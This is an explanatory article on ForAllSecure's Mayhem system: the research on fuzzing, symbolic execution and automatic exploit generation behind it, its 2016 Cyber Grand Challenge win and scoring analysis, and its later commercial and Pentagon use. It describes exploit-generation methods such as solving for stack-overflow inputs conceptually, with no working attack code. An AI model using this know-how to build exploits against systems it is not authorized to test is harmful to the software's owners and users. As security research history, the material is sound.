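# ForAllSecure and Mayhem: the machine that won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

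## The company's founders and the research behind Mayhem

ForAllSecure was a computer security company in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. Its main system, Mayhem, searches software for security flaws without human help. In August 2016 a version of Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines that the US defense research agency DARPA held in Las Vegas. The company later sold Mayhem as a testing product, and the security firm Bugcrowd bought ForAllSecure in November 2025.

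David Brumley, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert of Carnegie Mellon University founded ForAllSecure in 2012. Brumley was a professor who had earned his doctorate there in 2008, and the other two were students of electrical and computer engineering. The computing association USENIX describes the company as "bent on securing the world's software against exploitable bugs". Brumley described the aim shortly before the 2016 contest in Daniel Tkacik's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*. He said that only a program's developer could check the program, "but we want to free that ability for everyone."

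The idea dates from Brumley's time as Stanford University's computer security officer, from 1998 to 2003. In a 2021 interview on Cloudflare TV's *Founder Spotlight*, he said attackers there would repeatedly discover a new flaw, write an attack for it and break into all the machines. He wanted to find such flaws first, including in products from Microsoft and other vendors, because the organization running the software suffers the break-in. He said some people at first called this "a little bit unethical".

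A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want. An exploit is an input that uses a vulnerability to take control of the program or read secret data from it, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw or stops attackers from using it. Vendors usually ship a program as a binary, the machine code that a computer runs, and don't release the source code its programmers wrote, so anyone checking other people's software usually has to work on binaries.

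Avgerinos and Rebert picked the name Mayhem in 2011 because they wanted a name for a system that "breaks" programs, according to *The Story of Mayhem* (Mastilak, 2021). The name has since referred to three different things: a 2012 university prototype (research Mayhem), the machine that competed in 2016 (contest Mayhem) and the later product (commercial Mayhem).

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

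Fuzzing means running a program on many mutated inputs to see which make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find inputs that reach a chosen part of the code.

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number x, and a faulty piece of code runs only if 3x + 5 = 3047. Only one of the 2³² possible values passes the test, so a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution leaves x open, records the test's condition, and passes the equation to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns x = 1014 at once. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques in Cyber Reasoning Systems* (Brooks, 2017) describes a general weakness of standard fuzzing, which usually fails at branches that need a very specific input. But fuzzing is fast, at hundreds of tests per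 second according to ForAllSecure, while a single symbolic run can take seconds or longer, and the company came to use both together.

Path explosion is a worse problem for symbolic execution than slow runs are. Each branch, a point where a test determines which way the program goes, can double the number of paths through the code. Thirty independent branches give 2³⁰ paths, over a billion, and a loop can make the number infinite.

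A crash doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the bug that caused it. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, Brumley's group described running a crude fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from one directory of a Linux system. In 13 minutes, the script produced 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. Only five of those bugs let an attacker take over the program. A developer with limited time would want to know which five, and a working exploit proves that a bug is one of them.

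### Exploits from source code

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, turned the search for an exploit into a problem for a solver. They wrote two conditions on an input ε. The first, Π_bug, holds if ε drives the program into a memory error. The second, Π_exploit, holds if the processor then jumps to code that the attacker has supplied. An exploit is any input for which

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true.

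Their worked example is iwconfig, a Linux utility for wireless settings, which copied its first argument into a fixed space in memory without checking the length. The AEG system explored the source code symbolically until it reached the unsafe copy, then solved for an argument long enough to overflow the space. It ran the compiled program on that argument to learn the layout of memory, especially the location of the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when a function ends. AEG could then write out the second condition, that the attacker's code must be in memory and the return address must point to it. The solver produced a string that satisfied every condition, and AEG ran the program on it to confirm that a command line opened. The whole process took less than a second.

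The group reduced the number of paths by restricting the search to inputs likely to cause trouble, a method they named preconditioned symbolic execution. An overflow needs a long input, for example, so the search can skip short ones. If a loop copies a text of up to 42 characters, ordinary symbolic execution follows a separate path for each possible length, while fixing the length leaves one path. AEG also prioritized paths where it had already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who has miscounted once will miscount again nearby.

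AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking 114.6 seconds on average and 21 minutes at most. Two exploits used previously unreported vulnerabilities. KLEE, the existing tool on which the group had built AEG, found only one of the bugs by itself. Ten exploits needed no hints from the user. Five required the user to specify part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address, and one, against a small web server, required nearly the whole request. The group took the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, and their results table covers only successes, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The group also assumed that the target machine lacked two common defenses, random shuffling of memory addresses and a block on running code from memory meant for data.

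Practitioners were not all impressed. Before the paper's presentation a critic signing as "dave" took it apart on the Dailydave mailing list. "Trivial problems are easy to automate", the message ran, and nothing in the results supported the claim that AEG "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". The critic named earlier tools that automated some exploitation, and pointed out that one of the new vulnerabilities was in an old version of Expect, a scripting language whose users can run commands anyway. (The critic placed the other in iwconfig. It was in a download tool called htget.)

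The complaint about significance seems right, because Avgerinos and colleagues themselves wrote that most attacks of the kind they had newly found were "not terribly exciting".

The new part was joining two steps. Earlier systems, such as Sean Heelan's from 2009, needed someone to supply an input that already crashed the program. Heelan later judged in *PhD Thesis* that his solver-based method was workable on devices with few protections, but too limited to be a reasonable path to exploit generation in the real world.

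### Research Mayhem

AEG needed source code. At a 2010 hacking contest called smpCTF, the group worked around this by running a binary through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code. After a few manual fixes, AEG produced an exploit in under 60 seconds. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues removed the need for source code.

A binary lacks the names, types and boundaries of the program's variables, which makes analysis slower, but it contains the details that determine whether an exploit works. For example, copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte space is an error in the source code, but it is harmless if the compiler rounds the space up to 16 bytes, as compilers often do.

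Some existing tools kept every unfinished path in memory, which was quick until the memory ran out. Others followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each, repeating millions of instructions. On echo, a tiny program that prints its arguments, exploring every path took about 25 seconds with all paths in memory and 1,400 seconds one at a time. Research Mayhem started by keeping paths in memory and, on reaching a limit, saved some of them to disk along with the conditions it had collected. To resume a saved path without repeating the slow symbolic execution, it ran the program at normal speed, on an input that met those conditions, up to the point where it had stopped.

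The other obstacle was memory addresses that depend on the input. To convert a capital letter to lowercase, a program typically uses the letter as a position in a table. If the letter is unknown, so is the address that the program reads. The group's first version picked one possible address and continued, which usually ruled out the bytes that the exploit needed, so it could not produce about 40% of the exploits. The published version worked out the range of addresses a read could touch and put the contents of that range into the formula. Where neighboring entries lay on a straight line, it replaced them with the equation of the line, which reduced the 256-entry lowercase table to three pieces. On one web server, this replacement cut the time to an exploit from 425 seconds to 192. The published version still assigned a single fixed address to each write to memory.

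The research version of Mayhem produced working exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, in times from two seconds to nearly four hours. Two of the vulnerabilities were new. Mayhem attached an exploit to every vulnerability it reported, so a report could not be a false alarm. However, a program with no report could still be exploitable. In the fuzzing experiment on 1,168 programs, Mayhem exploited four of the five exploitable bugs. On the fifth, the solver failed on one condition that turned out to be unnecessary. After the researchers deleted that condition by hand, Mayhem produced the exploit in less than five seconds.

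For 10 of the 29 programs, including six of the seven on Windows, the researchers started the research version of Mayhem from an input already known to cause a crash, so it had to turn the crash into an exploit but did not have to find the flaw. When they shortened the supplied input in six such cases, removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem miss its time limit. It was also 3.4 times slower than AEG on programs that both could handle, and like AEG it did not try to get past the two standard defenses. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, as of February 2013 tools of this kind could handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but the research version of Mayhem could not handle bugs deep inside a program like Internet Explorer.

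### Veritesting

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) addressed the number of paths, which better storage does not reduce. Its example is a seven-line program that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character either is a B or is not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths. The research version of Mayhem and three other tools did not find the bug within an hour. With veritesting, the group found it in 47 seconds and covered every path.

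Veritesting merges execution paths. After the first character, the count is 1 if that character is a B and 0 otherwise. Ordinary symbolic execution follows the two cases separately to the end. Veritesting combines them into a single formula, "1 if B, otherwise 0", and moves on to the next character. At the end, the solver checks once whether the resulting expression can equal 75. The method works on stretches of code that are easy to summarize. When the tool reaches a request to the operating system, or a jump whose destination depends on a calculation, it goes back to following paths one by one.

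The group added path merging to the research version of Mayhem and tested it on 1,023 Linux programs for 30 minutes each. It found 148 bugs, compared with 76 without merging, though it missed 13 of those 76. The share of code that the tests reached rose from 34.71% to 40.02%, with coverage improving in 446 programs and getting worse in 206. Each path explored led to an average of 4.6 new ones, down from 13, and that difference compounds with every step deeper into a program. Merged formulas are harder to solve, and the solver's share of the running time rose from 19% to 63%. The group later ran the tool across the entire Debian Linux collection.

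ForAllSecure later described the work as the first to break an "exponential cliff", with formulas that grow only in proportion to the program. The paper is more modest, crediting earlier researchers with merging paths and noting that a solver may still have to reason about exponentially many paths inside one compact formula. On the 1,023 programs, the technique found twice as many bugs and raised coverage by about five percentage points, much smaller gains than the 2¹⁰⁰ example might suggest.

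Carnegie Mellon owns four US patents on the founders' research and licensed them exclusively to the company. None of the three papers dealt with repairing programs automatically, and Brumley has written that before the Cyber Grand Challenge, patching "wasn't something we had done".

### Hacking contests at Carnegie Mellon

The founders also came from a university, Carnegie Mellon, with a strong record in capture the flag, hacking contests in which teams break into programs to collect hidden data. Its team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, formed in 2009 and, according to Business Wire, has competed since 2010 at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. Brumley was an original member and became its faculty adviser. In August 2016, days after ForAllSecure's win in the same city, Tkacik reported the team's third DEF CON title in four years. By August 2025 it had nine titles, the university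 announced in *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight*.

Brumley also co-founded picoCTF, a contest that draws tens of thousands of high school students a year, according to Cloudflare TV. Carnegie Mellon University lists five of the eight people in the photograph of ForAllSecure's winning team as its graduates, including the engineers John Davis and Tyler Nighswander.

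## How Mayhem played and won the Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge was an attack-and-defense capture-the-flag contest, in which each side protected its own copies of some programs while breaking into everyone else's. The competing machines, which DARPA called cyber reasoning systems, had to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities on their own. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast, Tyler Nighswander recalled that DARPA created a new, very simple operating system for the contest so that nobody could simply use an existing tool. ForAllSecure adapted the research version of Mayhem and wrote a lot of new software, including the part that patched programs.

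### The qualifying event

According to lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), a computer security summer school, the contest began with 104 teams, and 28 took part in the qualifying event on June 3, 2015. Each machine received 131 previously unseen binaries and had 24 hours to work on them. For each binary, it could submit a patched version, called a replacement binary, and a proof of vulnerability, the contest's standard form of exploit, which the referee could check automatically. At this stage, an input that crashed the original program counted as proof.

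ForAllSecure's machine was one of the top seven, which went on to the final. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine had found vulnerabilities in 65 of the programs and rewritten 94, but came ninth because of one serious fault and missed the final.

The qualifying event also had a rule that the final lacked. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, describe it in *House Rules* (2018). The referee attacked every replacement binary with exploits from the program's own authors, and a replacement that blocked none of them scored zero. A machine that sent back the original program unchanged therefore scored zero for it, even if it had also found an exploit.

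### The rules of the final

The final took place on August 4, 2016, in a hotel ballroom in Las Vegas. The seven machines stood on a stage with no outside network connection, and a robotic arm carried discs of game data out to the officials. The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, records 96 rounds with 270 seconds of play in each. The referee brought in 82 services, small network programs each with at least one planted flaw, and kept each in play for at least 15 rounds. Usually 15 services were in play at once.

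To prove that a rival's service was vulnerable, a machine now had to do more than simply crash it. It could crash the service with two processor registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, set to values agreed in advance, which stood in for taking over the program. Or it could read four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data.

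For each service in each round, the referee calculated

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a replacement binary failed the referee's tests of normal behavior or used over 5% more time or memory than the original. The security score was 2, or 1 if any rival exploited the service in that round. The evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies of the service the machine exploited.

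If Mayhem left a service unpatched, no rival exploited it, and Mayhem exploited the copies of three of its six rivals, it earned 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 300 points. Exploiting all six would have earned the maximum of 400. A machine that did nothing earned 200 points for a service if no rival exploited it and 100 if one did.

When a machine patched a service by replacing its binary, the service went offline for one round and scored zero. Rivals also received the replacement before it went live, so they could study it for remaining flaws or copy the patch.

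A simplified illustration (not a formula that Mayhem used) gives an idea of when patching in advance was worth that price. Suppose the patch is perfect and n rounds remain after the lost one. With probability p, a rival will exploit the unpatched service in every round, and otherwise nobody ever will. Patching now earns 0 once and then 200 in each of n rounds. Leaving the service alone earns 100p + 200(1 − p) = 100(2 − p) per round on average, over n + 1 rounds. Patching pays only if

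200n > 100(n + 1)(2 − p), that is, if p > 2/(n + 1).

With 14 rounds left after the lost one, patching is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 2/15, or about 13%. With three rounds left, the chance has to be above 50%, and with one round left, patching is never worthwhile. The evaluation factor multiplies both sides equally, so it doesn't affect these thresholds.

But a machine could also prepare a patch and deploy it only after an attack. If an attack comes, the machine scores 100 points in that round, zero in the next, and 200 in each of the remaining n − 1. Patching in advance scores more on average than waiting only if p is above 2/3, however many rounds remain.

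### How contest Mayhem found and proved flaws

In the contest, Mayhem ran a fuzzer alongside the founders' symbolic execution. Brumley (2018) wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the team learned during the contest that it was a mistake to look for the single best technique. Fuzzing made 67% of the final bug discoveries and symbolic execution made 33%. The split understates the role of symbolic execution, which often reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug. Mayhem also moved computing power toward programs where it kept finding new bugs.

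In April 2017, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity asked whether adding a solver to a fuzzer made it 10% better or 1% (quoted in Manouchehri, 2017, *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*). *Hacking Without Humans* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018), a set of student slides summarizing magazine articles about the contest, gives a partial answer. It reports that Mayhem found crashes in 67 of the 82 services. Fuzzing and symbolic execution each found crashes in 62 services, 57 of them the same, so symbolic execution added five to the fuzzer's total, or about 8%. Because the two methods exchanged work, the fuzzer would probably have found crashes in fewer than 62 services on its own.

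After a crash, Mayhem had two ways to build a proof of vulnerability. It could change parts of the crashing input, observe how the program's state at the crash changed, and work out an input that put the required values in the registers. It could also apply the solver-based method of AEG and research Mayhem to the crashing path. Some services required the client to repeat a fresh random number or solve a small arithmetic puzzle. A fixed input can't pass such a test, so Mayhem could put a solver inside the proof to compute the answer during the attack.

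Mayhem exploited far fewer services than it crashed. The engineer Nighswander (2017) reported in *CGC Wrapup Video*, a message to the Dailydave mailing list, that Mayhem had exploited 11. The malfunction described below explains part of the gap, since many of the 82 services arrived after Mayhem had stopped submitting usable work.

### How it decided what to patch

Mayhem could change a binary in two ways. General hardening added protections whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw: guard values that reveal an overflow, checks on where the program jumps, and the two standard defenses that the research version of Mayhem had never tried to bypass. Bug-specific patches, made after Mayhem found a crash, added a check to the code around the bug. The check passes while the program runs normally and fails during an attack, which shuts down the service before the attack can succeed.

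As soon as a binary arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, inputs that captured how the original program behaved. It replayed them on several candidate patched versions to see whether anything had broken and how much slower each one ran. Brumley wrote that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it might be better to keep running the original, flawed binary unless an attack seemed likely.

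Alexandre Rebert told Vamosi that the best way to decide when to patch would have been to see one round into the future. Mayhem used clues instead. If it found a bug within seconds of starting on a binary, it patched, because its rivals would probably find the bug too. The referee also reported when a machine's own service had crashed, which meant someone had found a bug, though not necessarily an exploit.

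ForAllSecure guessed that some rivals would patch after any crash, and tried to provoke them into it. When Mayhem had an input that crashed a service but couldn't exploit it, it sent the input anyway, so that the other machine might waste a round replacing the service. When it had no crashing input, it sent fake attacks to confuse anyone analyzing the traffic. The rules encouraged this by letting a machine launch up to 10 proofs per round against each service of each rival, with no penalty for failures.

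Mayhem also fell for a decoy. Raytheon's machine, Rubeus, put a fake flaw into most of its replacement binaries, a simple overflow that was easy to find and exploit in a normal test environment but impossible to reach on the contest hardware. According to the slides by Zhang and colleagues, Mayhem attacked this flaw repeatedly and never scored against a binary containing it. Only one of Rubeus's rivals avoided the decoy completely.

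### The malfunction

During the game, ForAllSecure's engineers could see some of the network traffic. They noticed that Mayhem had sent nothing for a whole round, and then nothing in the next rounds either. Since it always sent at least a decoy, something had to be wrong. The team asked DARPA to restart the machine, and officials paused the game to check. They found no fault in the hardware or the game's own systems, so they refused to restart Mayhem under the rule of full autonomy. The team assumed it had lost and started handing out its spare T-shirts.

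Nobody has established the cause. Officials told the team that Mayhem was submitting work for rounds that had already ended, and the referee's system was rejecting it. Nighswander suspected that data was coming in faster than Mayhem could process it, perhaps because a disk in its main database machine had failed. Another team member, Ned, thought that some problem slowed the system after enough hours, and said the team had never rehearsed for that long. They had kept few logs because the contest would happen only once.

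Accounts differ on how long Mayhem was out of action. Defense One (2016) reported that it was out for about half of the 96 rounds. In *the only winning move*, a study of the contest data, the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016) wrote that it was out for the last 30 or so. Nighswander wrote that Mayhem "started degrading around round 30".

The scores that fuzyll extracted for each round, numbered from 0, fit Nighswander's version. In every round from 7 to 29, Mayhem scored more than a machine that did nothing would have, by as much as 819 points in round 22. It fell just below that baseline in round 30, beat it in a few later rounds, the last of them round 37, and never beat it in the remaining 58. Between rounds 38 and 70, Mayhem was mostly level with the baseline or a few points behind, perhaps because some of its older patches were still running slightly slower than the originals. The two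 scores were identical from round 71 to round 94, which may be why fuzyll counted about 30 silent rounds.

### The result

DARPA (2016) confirmed the next morning that Mayhem had won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, won $1 million. Mechanical Phish, from the Shellphish team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, won $750,000 after two more days of checking. Mayhem went straight on to play against human teams at DEF CON.

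Splitting the scores at the point where Mayhem stopped earning anything from its own work gives the following totals.

| Machine | Rounds 0–37 | Rounds 38–95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 110,327 | 159,715 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 101,498 | 160,538 | 262,036 |
| Mechanical Phish | 101,477 | 152,975 | 254,452 |
| Machine that did nothing | 98,400 | 160,100 | 258,500 |
| Theoretical maximum | 224,800 | 344,000 | 568,800 |

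Mayhem won with 47% of the theoretical maximum score. It led Xandra by 8,829 points after round 37. Mayhem was effectively switched off for the last 58 rounds, but its lead shrank by only 823 points. Xandra was the only machine to outscore it in those rounds, although the other five kept working.

Rebert's explanation was that being down turned out to be "a pretty good strategy". Mayhem's unpatched services ran perfectly and lost no rounds to replacement, and rivals rarely exploited them. The data support this. The share of services in play that at least one machine exploited fell from an average of about 25% per round through round 37 to about 14% afterward, no doubt partly because Mayhem was no longer attacking.

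### Would doing nothing have worked?

As fuzyll pointed out, a machine that did nothing would have come third, ahead of five of the seven finalists, and won $750,000. In the calculation, such a machine scores 100 points for a service in any round where someone exploited a rival's copy of that service, and 200 otherwise.

fuzyll's analysis has two caveats. It relies on the organizers' scores, which fuzyll had not audited. It may also miss exploits that failed because every rival had already patched, but that would have worked against a machine that never patched, and these could change the ranking. Machines proved a vulnerability in a service 259 times, counting each service once per round. If there were 41 more cases with such a hidden exploit, a machine that did nothing would have dropped to fourth, behind Mechanical Phish. Rivals would also have earned points by exploiting the passive machine,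 which would have narrowed the gap.

Still, Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, reached a similar view of the game. They found that the machines had proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services, so patching only in response to an attack would have scored higher. Several teams lost points by replacing services in advance and gained nothing from it. At least two also badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements. Mechanical Phish scored 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, when doing nothing would have earned 8,700. Without that loss, it would have finished ahead of the machine that did nothing.

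The speed and memory limits didn't reward precise repairs over general hardening as well as the designers had wanted. The contest's programs were so small that one extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organizers had padded them with an unnecessary PDF file and a calculation over its contents. Teams found they could remove the padding and use the memory and running time this saved for general defenses. Price and colleagues thought that attacking the programs with their authors' own exploits, as in the qualifying event, might have given teams more reason to patch and better shown how well they could do it.

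fuzyll nevertheless thought the design sound, because a machine could score consistently well only with both a patch and a proof, and blamed the high score for doing nothing on the difficulty of the problem and the incomplete state of the machines.

### Did the ranking mean anything?

In his April 2017 message, Aitel also asked whether there was "any REAL difference between the competitors", or whether the final score was "essentially noise" as a guide to which bugs each machine could find. He complained in *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017) that performance counted for so much that the scores obscured the information that mattered.

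DARPA ran the final only once, so nobody can say how much the order would change in a second game. But Mayhem played this one much better than its rivals while it worked, and its early lead looks like more than luck. Through round 37, Mayhem was 11,927 points ahead of the machine that did nothing. Xandra and Mechanical Phish were each about 3,100 points ahead of that machine, and the other four finalists were behind it.

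The evidence is mixed on whether Mayhem was better than its rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 services, the most of any machine, against Mayhem's 11, though Mechanical Phish had far more working rounds. mechanicalnull, a security blog, notes that only Mechanical Phish exploited the contest's version of crackaddr, a historic flaw that a commentator at the event called the Everest of program analysis. *Xandra* (2018), an article by that machine's builders, ranks their machine first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation.

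Most of the flaws that the machines proved were stack overflows, the kind of error in AEG's iwconfig example, according to a breakdown by Chris Eagle, one of the scoring designers, that Stortz (2017) quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*. Eagle saw only one legitimate exploit of the more complicated memory that programs request while running. In at least five of the 20 services, the machines found vulnerabilities that the programs' authors had not intended.

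Researchers later fixed 20 flaws that Mayhem had failed to patch. In *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022), they turned parts of the contest's binaries back into source code and ran two existing repair tools on them. Together the tools fixed 85 of 148 flaws, including those 20.

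## Mayhem on real software: the commercial product and the Pentagon contracts

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested Mayhem only on small programs written for the contest, but the founders had already run the research version on ordinary software from Debian, a free version of Linux. In his 2018 article, Brumley described a run that spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 programs. It produced 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 new bugs, and 250 exploits that opened a shell, which lets an attacker run commands. Brumley put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. For comparison, he mentioned an expert who had earned $145,000 for three working exploits at a 2016 hacking contest.

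### What the Debian figures leave out

The two prices seem to come from an earlier, smaller run. Avgerinos and colleagues reported in 2014 that they had tested 33,248 Debian programs and found 11,687 bugs, with 152 confirmed exploits. At 28 cents each, those bugs cost about $3,270, or $21.50 per exploit. The same calculation with Brumley's later counts gives about $15.50 per exploit. The group used its own cluster of machines, so the 28 cents was an estimate of what the work would have cost on Amazon's cloud. Brumley's running time is also uncertain, since he also gave a total of three years of processor time, or about 42 minutes per program.

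The number of bugs depends on how one counts them. The group sorted crashes by the chain of function calls that led to each one, so a single mistake that the program could reach by two routes might count twice. The run also surely missed many bugs. The tool gave every program the same generic input of up to three very short arguments and, usually, a 24-byte file. In 9,517 of the 33,248 programs, it never reached a branch that depended on its input, so it hardly tested them.

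The prices cover only computing time, not the work of checking each crash, deciding whether it matters and writing a fix. The group found out how much work that was when it began reporting bugs to Debian in June 2013. *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs* (Edge, 2013) reports that the group limited itself to one bug per program and five per package, and still had about 1,200 to report. Each report came with a script and input to reproduce the crash. Edge expected many duplicates, because one flaw in a shared library can crash every program that uses it.

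Alexandre Rebert confirmed on a security mailing list that most of the bugs had no security implications. Mayhem had given the programs arguments, files, settings and typed input, but no network traffic. A crash was therefore a security risk only if the program ran with special privileges, or if an attacker could get someone to open a malicious file with it. Only people who knew the program well could judge the second case. Rebert called this "an unsatisfying solution", because it left the burden with Debian's maintainers and the programs' authors.

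One participant in the Debian discussion objected that two weeks' notice before publication was too short, pointing out that many of those authors were unpaid. The Mayhem team replied that the two weeks were for judging how serious a bug was, and offered to wait longer. By the time of the 2014 paper, Debian had adopted 162 fixes from the reports, equal to just over 1% of the bugs, though the group had trouble reporting so many bugs.

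Edge blamed the large number of reports on Mayhem being closed source. If developers could run it themselves, he argued, they would find and fix the bugs as part of their normal work. ForAllSecure later built a product for this kind of use, but for paying customers.

### From contest machine to product

For the contest, Mayhem had to run once, in front of the people who built it. ForAllSecure had to install the product repeatedly at unfamiliar sites, Brumley told Eversden (2020) in *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity*. The company went through 10 versions with its first military users and added tutorials. In ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley recalled version 0.4 as "terrible in more than one dimension". Military customers wanted to install Mayhem on their own secure networks, partly because its results could be classified,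 while companies often ran it on a commercial cloud. Supporting both took perhaps 20% longer.

The product ran on Linux instead of the contest's simplified operating system. In *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner*, Brumley told CyberScoop in 2017 that a Windows version would come soon. Three years later, Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* still described Mayhem as working only on Linux. It also reported that Brumley had put aside the machine's attack features because he thought defense was more important.

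The plans for automatic patching changed as well. In 2017, Brumley told CyberScoop that the Defense Department was largely interested in Mayhem's "self-healing" abilities, and the first contract included custom patches. By 2020, he had decided that finding flaws, patching them and choosing a strategy would each take years to turn into a product, and early users had steered the company toward finding flaws first. Lawyers also thought that a customer who let Mayhem rewrite a vendor's program might break the license or lose the right to support. Brumley still hoped to offer patching later. In the meantime, the product included regression testing, which Mayhem had used in the contest to check its patches.

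### How a developer uses Mayhem

Simonite describes a test at Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites. In late 2019, the security engineer David Haynes tried Mayhem on software that resizes images. For such a test, a developer packages the compiled program with whatever it needs to run and supplies some ordinary inputs, which in Haynes's case were several photos.

Mayhem then combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, starting from the samples. At Cloudflare, it turned the photos into a mess of gray and black pixels that crashed the program. The developer gets the crashing input and reruns the program on it to see the failure and look for the cause. After fixing the bug, the developer can use the same input to check whether the crash is gone, then keep it as a test for later versions. In its press release on the 2020 defense contract, ForAllSecure (2020) said that Mayhem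 builds a collection of such tests automatically.

Haynes told Simonite that fuzzing was still uncommon in industry because most tools needed too much careful adaptation to each program. Mayhem needed less, so Cloudflare could use fuzzing more routinely.

A crash that a developer can reproduce is a real bug, although it may not be a security problem, as the Debian reports showed. But many security flaws never cause a crash. A photo service might, for example, show one customer's pictures to another without crashing. Ruoyu Wang of Arizona State University, who was on the Mechanical Phish team in 2016, told Simonite that automatic bug finders could not help much with complex internet services or software packages.

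ForAllSecure later added products that covered more than crashes in compiled programs. Bugcrowd (2025) listed them when it bought the company. One tests APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other, often over the web. It attacks an interface automatically to find and confirm flaws. Bugcrowd advertised "100% accuracy" for this but gave no test results.

Another product deals with the software bill of materials, a list of the outside components in a program. The list may include components that the program never uses. The product observes the program as it runs to identify risky components and unused code that the developer could remove. The company also sold developers of large language models practice environments in which an AI agent learns by running and breaking real software.

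### What Mayhem found

The best-documented findings are in objdump, a standard tool for inspecting binaries. A company engineer chose it because others had already fuzzed its main library heavily and new bug reports had become rare, so any further bugs would suggest that Mayhem could find what other tools missed. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* lists 12 bugs, found in about 60 hours on one workstation. Three corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code, eight could reveal the contents of memory, and one only caused a crash.

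Each of the 12 bugs has an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and the library's maintainer, who did not work for ForAllSecure, wrote the fixes. To avoid inflating the count, the engineer reported only one or two bugs per file format each morning, then added the maintainer's fixes and restarted the test, so that any new crash had to have a different cause. But the engineer did not run an ordinary fuzzer for the same 60 hours, so the experiment can't show how many of the bugs such a fuzzer would have missed.

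The evidence for the bug in Cloudflare's image software is a customer's account. Haynes described the bug to Simonite but would not share the image because he considered it a security risk. Cloudflare later made Mayhem a standard part of its security tools. Simonite also reported that Netflix had paid a reward to two ForAllSecure interns, who used Mayhem to find a flaw in software for sending video from a phone to a television. Netflix presumably accepted that bug as genuine. Simonite credited Mayhem with finding another bug, from early 2020, in OpenWRT, software that runs on millions of networking devices, but he quoted nobody from the OpenWRT project.

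As a trial, the Pentagon had ForAllSecure look for flaws in the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. According to Simonite, Mayhem found a vulnerability within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. Simonite named neither the plane nor the manufacturer. Inside Defense reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project, said its tools had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in aircraft software within minutes. This supports Simonite's general account, but the office was describing a project with several suppliers and did not say how serious the flaws were.

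### The Pentagon contracts

The Defense Innovation Unit helps the US military buy commercial technology. In 2017, it started Project Voltron to see whether tools like those in the Cyber Grand Challenge could find and repair flaws in weapon systems. A Senate committee had suggested exploring such tools, according to ForAllSecure's *How Mayhem Revolutionized U.S. Department of Defense Weapon Systems Security*. A 2018 government report found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems the Defense Department had tested between 2012 and 2017.

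CyberScoop reported that ForAllSecure's first Voltron contract was a two-year deal worth at least $1 million, for defensive uses only. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* confirms that another supplier was GrammaTech, which had helped build the second-placed machine, Xandra. Brumley said he had turned down several foreign military organizations. Simonite wrote that the governments of China and Israel had both offered contracts.

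The next award gave the company its best-known business figure, $45 million. Eversden and Simonite both reported that amount, as did the headline of the company's own press release. The Defense Innovation Unit's official *Annual Report 2020* is more exact. It values the original prototype work at $6.3 million and describes the follow-on, dated April 23, 2020, as a production agreement "with a $45M ceiling". The ceiling is the most the military could spend under the five-year agreement, and the report's entry does not give the amount actually spent. Brumley also used the word "ceiling" in his announcement, which explained that any defense or intelligence organization could buy Mayhem under the agreement.

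The press release named four users: the Air Force's 96th Cyberspace Test Group and 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron, the Naval Sea Systems Command, and an Army research center for communications and intelligence systems. Eversden reported that all four had worked with the company throughout the prototype stage. ForAllSecure later claimed to have more than a dozen users in the department.

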